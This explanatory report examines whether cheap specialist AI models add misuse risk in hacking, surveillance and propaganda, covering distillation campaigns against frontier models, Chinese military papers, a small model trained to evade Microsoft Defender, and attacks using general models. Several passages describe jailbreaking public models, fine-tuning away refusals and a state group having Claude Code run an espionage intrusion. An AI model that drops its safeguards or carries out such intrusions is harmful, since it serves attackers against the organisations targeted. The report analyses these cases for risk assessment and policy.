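# Cheap specialist AI models and dangerous capability in hacking, chemistry, propaganda and automated targeting

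## What a specialist model is and how added danger is measured

A specialist AI model is trained or adapted to do one narrow kind of task well, such as solving competition mathematics, sorting messages or spotting vehicles in aerial photographs. It is usually much smaller than a general-purpose model, and the smallest ones run on a laptop. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. These companies run their frontier models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but nobody can apply these controls to a model running on a private machine.

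Most specialist models do routine, useful work, but hacking, chemical weapons research, propaganda and automated targeting also include some narrow tasks that a cheap model might do well. Whether this adds much danger depends on how good a small model can get at the task, and on how much the difficulty of the task was limiting what people could do.

### Weights, training and copying

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The number that sets each connection's strength is called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these numbers when the model's output is wrong. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters ("3B") takes up about 6 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. A model with 671 billion takes up about 1.3 terabytes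 and needs a group of linked data-centre chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model a huge and varied body of text or images, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The maker of a specialist model usually skips pre-training and starts from a base model that someone else paid to train.

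Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It can be very cheap. Some methods train only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, and one popular variant also compresses those weights to four bits each. That variant can fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters on a single graphics card, according to the survey of earlier work in *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce* (2025).

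Fine-tuning on examples shows the model what a good output looks like. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and the training process rewards the good ones. Human judges are slow, but for some tasks a computer can judge the attempts by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against a set of tests. With an automatic check like this, a trainer can use as many attempts as the hardware allows.

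Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have trained highly capable students on as few as 1,000 examples. Because a student needs a teacher, distillation by itself spreads existing ability rather than advancing the frontier. It works even on closed models, because any customer can collect their outputs.

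A model is open-weight when anyone can download its parameters. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can always open a closed model later but can't undo the release. The developer also can't monitor how people use the open model, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove its trained refusals. According to Tse and colleagues, who work at the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, the one remaining obstacle for the largest open models is the substantial computing power and skill needed to run and fine-tune them, which confines the risk mostly to well-resourced groups. That obstacle hardly exists for a 3B model.

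### Why a small model can keep up on a narrow task

The clearest recent demonstration is *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. The researchers took an open 3B model built for coding, trained it further on mathematics, programming and science problems, and compared it with models hundreds of times its size.

| Test | Subject | VibeThinker-3B (3B) | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Gemini 3 Pro (size undisclosed) |
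|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | Competition mathematics | 94.3 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 80.2 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | Harder programming contests | 38.6 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 70.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 93.4 | 92.6 | not given |

The mathematics result needs some care, because all three models score near the top of the scale, where a test can no longer separate good from very good, and because Xu and colleagues took the rivals' scores from published records instead of running those models themselves. On the harder programming test, the small model falls well behind. It did better in programming contests from April and May 2026, which it could not have memorised, passing 123 of 128 first attempts, against 122 for GPT-5.2 and 128 for the specialised GPT-5.3-Codex. So the small model does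 match its rivals within a range of difficulty, but it falls behind on harder problems.

The training combined distillation with automatic checks. Stronger models wrote several solutions to each problem, and Xu and colleagues kept the ones whose answers came out right or whose code ran. Reinforcement learning came next. For each question *q* the model wrote a batch of answers, and the share that passed the check, *p(q)*, set how much the question counted:

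w(q) = exp(−γ · D(p(q) ‖ 0.5))

Here D measures how far the pass rate is from one half, and γ is a positive constant that sets how fast the weight falls as D increases. The scheme concentrates training on questions the model gets right about half the time, because the model has nothing left to learn from questions it always solves, and questions it never solves produce no successful attempts to reward.

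Xu and colleagues suggest that small specialist models do much better at mathematics than at general science because reasoning consists of a few reusable procedures (search, checking constraints, correcting errors) that fit into a small number of parameters, while factual knowledge covers a vast number of separate items and needs more room. The results in the table fit this explanation, as do those of their earlier and even smaller model, which trailed the leading systems by 20 to 40 points on the science test (*Tiny Model, Big Logic*, 2025). But this is the developers' own hypothesis, and the earlier model was built on a base model trained mostly on mathematical text, so its gaps in knowledge may come partly from its training data rather than its size. A user can also make up for missing knowledge by giving the model the relevant documents. Tse and colleagues raise this problem for models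 whose developers have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and it applies equally to small models.

A large stock of labelled examples can produce a good specialist, as can an automatic check. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) describes models of under a billion parameters that rival frontier models at relation extraction, which means working out from a sentence how two people or things in it are connected. The specialists averaged 0.772 over seven general tests and 0.789 over two literary ones, and each did best on the kind of text it had trained on. They were not tested on tasks other than relation extraction. The frontier models worked "zero-shot", without any worked examples, so the comparison slightly favours the small models.

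For someone with a harmful project, a small model only has to be good enough for its step, though a large model given equal training may well do better. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) responds to the objection that large models have a better general grasp of language, and so should beat small models of the same generation on any language task, however narrow. It argues that developers can fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough, and split the work into pieces so simple that general understanding stops mattering.

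Small models therefore suit tasks that have many examples or an automatic check and don't require broad recall. Coding is a good fit when the code can be checked by running it. Laboratory work that takes weeks to produce a result is a poor fit, as are long projects with many unforeseen problems.

### What a fixed capability costs

A specialist is cheaper to run. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new AI processor and therefore not a neutral source, repeats an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The price of any given level of ability also keeps falling.

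In a study for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

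Other estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), put the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index for the whole market and found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and the buyer pays for every word. Zhu tracks what customers pay as they move to better models that write more, whereas someone who needs only one fixed ability can wait and use the cheapest model that has it. Epoch's measure is therefore more relevant to misuse than Zhu's, though Roodman and Bye themselves warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

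Both measures also rely on commercial prices, but a person who wants privacy will not buy from a company. More relevant to that person, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several broad tests.

### From test scores to uplift

Researchers who train a weak model often report how far it has moved towards a strong one. The share of the gap closed is

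(trained score − weak score) ÷ (strong score − weak score)

Suppose a small model scores 20 before training and 40 after it, and a strong model scores 70. The training has closed 20 points of a 50-point gap, or 40%. If the strong model had scored 90, the same training would have closed only 29% of the gap. The percentage is also unreliable when the weak and strong scores are close. If they are 68 and 70, a one-point gain by chance closes half the gap. Reports should therefore give all three scores alongside the percentage.

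It also describes a test, and a test is some distance from a harm. The measure that matters for danger is uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

"Success" here means that a particular person or group brings about a particular harmful result. The uplift from a specialist model depends on what they would otherwise use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain criminal succeeds 30% of the time with a specialist model. If the alternative is a patient search online, with a 10% success rate, the uplift is 20 points. If the alternative is a free general model with a 28% success rate, the uplift is only 2 points. A frontier model might raise the success rate to 45%, which would make the specialist's uplift negative, but only if the frontier model's developer let the criminal use it that way. Refusals, monitoring and the chance of arrest all make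 a frontier model less useful to the criminal, so a fair comparison has to include them.

Marginal risk is the same idea at the level of society. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. NIST notes that bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model does. The draft covers large general models, and NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people can also misuse many smaller, domain-specific ones, but leaves those out of scope.

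Tse and colleagues point out that comparing each model with what is already available can miss small increases in risk that add up over successive releases. If ten models in a row each add one point of risk over the model before, each looks harmless by comparison, but the total increase is ten points. Evaluators can catch this by also comparing each model with an older baseline, such as the tools people had before any of the ten came out. Tse and colleagues also find that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with any baseline.

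### Bottlenecks

Harmful projects usually have several steps, and NIST stresses that a model may help with only some of them. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A project has three independent steps, which a given group completes with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. All three must succeed, so the overall chance is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

A specialist model that raises the first step to 0.8 lifts the overall chance of success to 4%, while one that raises the last step to 0.8 lifts it to 8%. The second model adds more because its step was the most likely to fail. Even a perfect model for the first step could take the group no higher than 5%. In general, improving a step from *p* to *p′* multiplies the overall chance by *p′/p*, so a specialist model can add the most danger at the step where *p* is smallest.

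Because the probabilities multiply, using both models at once gives the group a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%, chance of success. This is far more than you would expect from the two separate gains, so testing models one at a time can miss what they do in combination. Retries can also raise the odds without a better model. Someone who can attempt the first step ten times, with an independent 0.2 chance each time, gets through it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Retrying is easy when a computer can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, as it often can in software, but harder when each attempt uses up materials or risks discovery.

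Two biology studies show the difference between helping someone with one step and helping them complete a project. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. The results are compatible because the first study measured only the written protocol, and completing an experiment also takes manual skill, equipment and practice. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a study of 153 people can miss a modest effect.

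### Novices, experts and volume

The same model can help some people much more than others. CSIS describes a ladder on which a state, a criminal organisation or a trained chemist already has many of the rungs, and AI supplies some of the missing ones.

Suppose an expert attempts the invented project, with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 at the three steps. A model that performs the first step at 0.8 doesn't help the expert, who already does better. A model that raises the last step to 0.8 increases the expert's chance of completing the project from about 8% to about 65%, while it increased the original group's chance only from 1% to 8%. A tool that solves the one problem on which experts are stuck can therefore add more danger per user than a tool that teaches beginners. Public discussion of AI misuse tends to focus on novices, with good reason, because there are far more of them.

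A novice can use a specialist model without training one. Tse and colleagues describe a division of labour in which a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result for ordinary users to download. Similarly, one skilled group has to build a specialist model only once for others to use it.

The third kind of help makes each attempt cheaper without making it more likely to succeed, and may even make it less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a swindler has $1,000 to spend on messages. At $1 each, with one in a hundred succeeding, the swindler gets 10 victims. With a weaker model that writes messages for 10 cents each, 0.8% of which succeed, the swindler gets 80. Measured per message, the weaker model's uplift is negative. Evaluators of this sort of activity therefore have to count successes per dollar or per month, and check that the other inputs grow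 along with the text. CSIS makes this last point about propaganda, where a model can supply endless text but not an audience that trusts it.

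## Copying American frontier models through their outputs

In 2026 two American AI companies and three government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models on a very large scale, in breach of the companies' terms of use. The developers they named mostly build large general models, so the accusations are only indirect evidence about cheap specialist models. But this is the best-documented case of people taking abilities from frontier models without the owners' consent.

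### The disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax conducted more than 13 million of these exchanges, mainly for agentic coding, in which a model writes software over many steps and runs other programs as it goes. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered coding, data analysis, image recognition and operating a computer. DeepSeek used about 150,000 to collect reasoning on many kinds of task and to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

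In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba of a later, bigger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in just over six weeks. Reuters saw the letter and described it in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign aimed specifically at "protected reasoning", the internal record a model makes as it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in late July, much smaller numbers than Anthropic's, and stopped the operation on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people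 working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. Anthropic at least named the kinds of record it had matched to each company, though it did not publish the records.

The American government's fullest statement on this copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory of 8 September from the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (cyber-defence) and the FBI (federal police). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The skills they list include software engineering, mathematics, step-by-step reasoning and agentic work, as well as legal tasks, customer service and creative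 writing. Z.AI employs some of the researchers behind Tse and colleagues' risk framework.

The agencies don't say how much time or money the companies saved in total. They write only of "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower spending on training a frontier model. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had been similarly vague in an April memorandum. He wrote that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

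The advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may have later versions of V3 in mind, since DeepSeek kept updating it, but DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 to train the original R1.

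### How much the copying explains

Chinese officials responded to the charge in July at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

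LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation, because the distiller never obtains the model's weights or source code and copyright doesn't protect what a model does. Even if it is lawful, distillation could still be a very effective shortcut.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has helped to train open models, tried to estimate how much this copying helps in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Lambert's own team fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion. MiniMax and Moonshot may therefore have gathered enough to improve their models noticeably, whereas DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. But volume is a crude measure,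 and Lambert adds that outputs from a given teacher model sometimes make the student model worse.

The agencies go much further and call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data but not of how much their models gained from it. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the American outputs. Neither Anthropic's disclosure nor the agencies' case against DeepSeek and Moonshot includes such a comparison.

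People who build models tend to think the effect is smaller. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, grants that training on frontier outputs is an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, agrees. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models, to train Kimi K3, the large model it released in July 2026. Lambert disputes this, and thinks the two models were released too close together for Fable 5's outputs to have had any effect on K3's training. Moonshot denies that it built K3 by distillation.

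CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, offers a more worrying reading in which the size of each gain matters less. It argues that each new generation of American models lets Chinese developers keep whatever they learn from it, just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research itself. MiniMax already says that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* instead predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, felt most by the independent laboratories and least by big companies with plenty of their own data. For large models, "one factor among several" seems the better-supported description of copying, mainly because so much of the work comes after it.

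### What Chinese military papers describe

Small models appear more clearly in the dozens of Chinese papers that Cheung (2026) reviewed in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* for the Jamestown Foundation, an American institute that studies China. Reuters checked the papers and added two dozen cases, in a story carried by MyJoyOnline. The table sorts the main examples by how far the work had progressed. PLA stands for the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

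| Institution | Teacher | Job of the small model | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Army Engineering University | None (a survey) | Attacking other models' safety training | Proposed |
| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | Sorting social media posts | Classifier developed, use in monitoring proposed |
| PLA National University of Defense Technology | Not given | Processing images on drones | Designed for drones, no field use reported |
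| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Summarising source code | Tested against the teacher |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Not given | Recognising targets at sea | Tested in simulated operations |
| China Electronics Technology Group | Chinese security models | Recognising faces in street cameras | Built for camera chips, no installation reported |

The code-summarising model comes closest here to being a specialist that matches a larger system. Its makers found no significant difference between its summaries and GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. They couldn't send classified code to an outside company, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise other code and trained a domestic model on those summaries to run inside military networks. The unit gained privacy rather than a new capability, since GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and summarising code is a modest skill that many free models now have.

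A distilled tool for attacking other models would fully qualify as a harmful specialist. The Army Engineering University paper notes that such tools work very well against commercial models, but it is a survey of existing methods and does not show that the military has such a tool. Cheung also credits a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group with building tools for intelligence collection, malware detection and tracing cyberattacks. The paper cited for this is also a survey, and two of the three uses are defensive.

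Cheung writes that distilled models are "either already being used, or are proposed to be used" for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. None of the examples above comes with a record of use in the field, but they may have been used, because armies seldom publish what they deploy. Cheung estimates that the papers appear one to two years after the work, so they describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024 and show the minimum of what China can do.

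The link to American models is weaker than the accusations suggest. Cheung acknowledges that most of the public-security work distilled Chinese models, although some of those may have been trained on the outputs of American ones. Shrinking an image model to fit on a drone is ordinary engineering that needs no access to Claude or GPT. Three of the review's footnotes also point to the wrong papers. One of them, for a claim about removing hidden marks from copied models, leads to an article on sorting text. Cheung concludes that distillation is important and problematic in Chinese AI but "not decisive".

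### What a small copy gains and what it misses

A small project needs far less material than the 13 million exchanges MiniMax collected. In one of the papers that Reuters reviewed for the story in AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages, less than a thousandth of MiniMax's total. They used the examples to train a 72B Alibaba model, which is not small. More recent work by the university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate groups of AI agents on programming problems.

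*The Distillation Game* (2026) is more useful for measuring what such copying achieves, because it compares several kinds of training on one small student model. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open model the same size as VibeThinker-3B. It learned from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and was tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set drawn from competitions.

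| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's worked reasoning | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's worked reasoning | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's worked reasoning | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the school problems, training on worked reasoning raised scores about 50 points more than training on answers alone, which helps to explain why developers go to such trouble to obtain it. On the competition problems, it added only one to five points. Assuming the teachers would have scored 95% on both tests, the best student closed 57% of the gap on the school problems and 16% on the competition problems. Even the large gain may overstate how well the method works. The untrained model scored below 1% on school arithmetic, which suggests that it often failed to set out an answer properly, and some of the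 improvement probably came from learning to do that.

Part of the difficulty is how little a customer sees. In the original form of distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, by minimising

Σₜ D(P_teacher(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_student(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁))

Here yₜ is the token at position t in an answer, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. As Lambert explains in Interconnects, companies that sell access to a model don't expose the information this requires. The copier has only the finished text, and trains the student to find that text likely, by minimising

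−Σₜ log P_student(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If the teacher gives one token a 60% chance and another 40%, the original method gives the student both numbers. The teacher's text contains only the token that was sampled, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

The other problem, which more text doesn't solve, is that much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, where the student has to learn from its own attempts rather than the teacher's. Lambert says generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in this training. Lambert expects copying to help most when a developer enters an unfamiliar field and needs a first set of good examples, perhaps a million prompts with answers. The developer then adds more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning, and the copied examples have been contributing a shrinking share of final performance.

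VibeThinker-3B shows how much further training can add after copying. It started from a stronger base model, and the copying was followed by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The weak results in *The Distillation Game* therefore probably reflect the limits of brief copying more than the limits of model size. The same method can be used for other tasks that a computer can mark, but without such a check, a copied model is limited to roughly what the examples taught it.

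A copy also tends to be narrower than its teacher. Kratsios conceded in the April memorandum that the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of American AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This is a serious shortcoming for a company competing with Anthropic, but it may not matter to someone who wants a model for one job.

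### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and Cheung writes that they may not. Kratsios thinks the copiers can deliberately remove them. None of the three reports testing this, but the way distillation works gives some reason to expect it. A student model learns to refuse from examples of refusal, and someone collecting good code has reason to discard those. The monitoring, account closures and other controls around a closed model aren't part of its answers, so the student can't learn them.

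The student model's developer can still add safety training or other restrictions. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude for politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use the replies to train its own models to avoid such subjects. For open-weight models, it makes little difference whether refusals were inherited or added later, since users can remove them either way.

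Safeguards on the teacher model limit what a copier can collect. If Claude refuses to write malware, it supplies no examples of malware to learn from. The skills that Anthropic lists, and those that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot, all have ordinary commercial uses. Coding and tool use are also useful to a hacker, but someone who wanted a specialist hacking model would have to copy these general skills and then do the harmful training separately.

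Someone building a small model for a single harmful task might not need an American frontier model at any stage. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. Open-weight models can now do much of this work without any company seeing it. Better protection for Claude and GPT would therefore slow down a company like MiniMax far more than it would slow down that person.

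## A small model trained to write malware, and the models attackers use

In 2025 Kyle Avery, a specialist at the security firm Outflank, trained a small open model to write malware that could evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a leading security product that monitors an organisation's computers for malicious programs. Avery started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and spent about three months and $1,500 training it. The trained model's malware completely evaded Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, published before Avery's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

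According to Avery, Anthropic's model succeeded in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts and DeepSeek's in fewer than 1 in 200. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* draws on the same interview but puts DeepSeek's R1 at 1.1%. The small model did several times better on either figure. Neither account includes the number of attempts or whether the large models couldn't do the task or refused to.

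The training was possible because a computer can automatically test whether a program works and whether Defender raises an alert. Avery guessed that before training, the model produced working malware perhaps once in a thousand tries, and that Defender would still have caught it.

The large models were therefore almost as bad at the task as the untrained small one. In the abstract of the talk *Training Specialist Models*, Avery attributes this to the big laboratories concentrating on broadly useful subjects, such as mathematics and competitive programming, and neglecting niche tasks, especially those they forbid. A large model given the same training might well have beaten Avery's, but the companies that own the best large models do not want to train them this way. General models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so the comparison may be different today.

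An 8% success rate is less of a limitation for someone who can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 57% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.92¹⁰), compared with less than 10% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time. On average, the specialist needs 12 or 13 attempts per success, and the general model needs at least 100. Those 100 requests for malware would also pass through Anthropic's servers, where its staff might notice them.

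The $1,500 doesn't include Avery's time. An experienced attacker's salary for three months would be many times that, and a beginner with the same budget would probably have failed. But Avery planned to release the model with the talk, and anyone who downloads it benefits from that expertise for free.

Besides evading Defender, an attacker has to choose a victim, get into the network, find something worth stealing and take it out before anyone reacts. Professionals have other ways past security products, and Tom's Hardware is more concerned about criminals getting leaked tools that testers like Outflank already use. Avery compared the model with other AI models, not with those tools, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help a criminal who already has them.

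Microsoft will also change Defender. At the same conference it announced Project Ire, an AI agent that reverse-engineers programs and judges whether they are malicious. Microsoft tested it on about 4,000 difficult files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Debuts AI Agent Able to Reverse Engineer Malware*. An update to Defender could cut the 8% sharply, though Avery or anyone else could then retrain the model against the new version.

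### Criminal chatbots and malware that calls a model

Criminals can buy a model instead of training one. Sellers have advertised chatbots made for hacking since at least 2023, when one called WormGPT became widely known. A later product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a tailor-made offensive toolset. Google's investigators found that it ran on open-source tools and public AI models such as Gemini, not a specialist model like Avery's, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. The public models were "jailbroken", meaning that someone had found prompts that got around their refusals.

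Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude published in September, describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude. The group secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details. Xanthorox is only one case, so we can't infer from it what every criminal chatbot contains, but a seller has little reason to pay for training when buyers can't easily tell which model is answering.

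Some attackers have built malware that connects to an AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers were using such malware in active operations. One example, PROMPTSTEAL, comes closest to the misuse of open models that people worry about. APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, used it to send requests to open models hosted online by the company Hugging Face. The models returned Windows commands for collecting files and system data (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

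Even here the attackers relied on Hugging Face, which could in principle block them, instead of running the model privately. A 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which would be hard to copy onto a victim's computer unnoticed. The task was also modest, since a competent programmer could have written the file-collecting commands in advance.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, uses one of Google's cheaper closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It sends the model a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. If Google blocks the program's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to the model's owner, the operators can replace it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in its official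 store.

### General models in recorded attacks

The most serious attacks on record have used general models differently, to run much of the operation. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude for most of the work in an espionage campaign. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude then ran commands and selected the next steps and the data to collect. The group got into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

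*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this campaign with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues classified each account's activity using a standard catalogue of techniques. The espionage group used 30 techniques and the median account used 16, but some low-risk accounts used more than 30. They argue that the group was unusual because of the software it had built around Claude, which let the model link one stage of an attack to the next, rather than because of the techniques it used.

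About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware and 65% used it to disguise files or code, so there is plenty of demand for the kind of help that Avery's model gives. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network, but their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for all accounts. Disguising malware was about equally common among the most and least dangerous users.

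Over the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic devised the score and gave extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, which helps explain why accounts used for it scored highly. The 832 accounts are only the banned ones with enough detail to classify. The figures are better evidence of what these users asked for than of how dangerous attackers in general have become.

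Anthropic's September report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases below all used general Claude models.

| Attackers | Reported scale | What they used AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Building tools, running phishing, sorting stolen data |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider | Searching for credentials, exploring networks, extracting data |
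| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Round-the-clock research into software flaws, reconnaissance |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | About 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions | Writing an exploit, managing several agents |

In the Russian case, when a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Avery trained a specialist model for roughly this task, but the spies used a general model and applied the automatic check during the operation instead of during training. Anthropic gives no success rate, so it is unclear which method works better. But a group that has a good general model and is willing to let it keep retrying may not need the specialist.

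According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company has published similar reports since February 2024 and by October 2025 had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some used for scams and propaganda. At that time, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities (IT Brew, 2025).

By May 2026 Google had found what it believes was the first "zero-day" exploit developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals had planned to use this one on a large scale against a popular administration tool, although it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google doesn't think they used Gemini. It inferred AI's involvement largely from the style of the code, which had textbook explanations and an invented severity rating. These are good signs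 that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, though Google notes that large models are good at spotting errors of this type.

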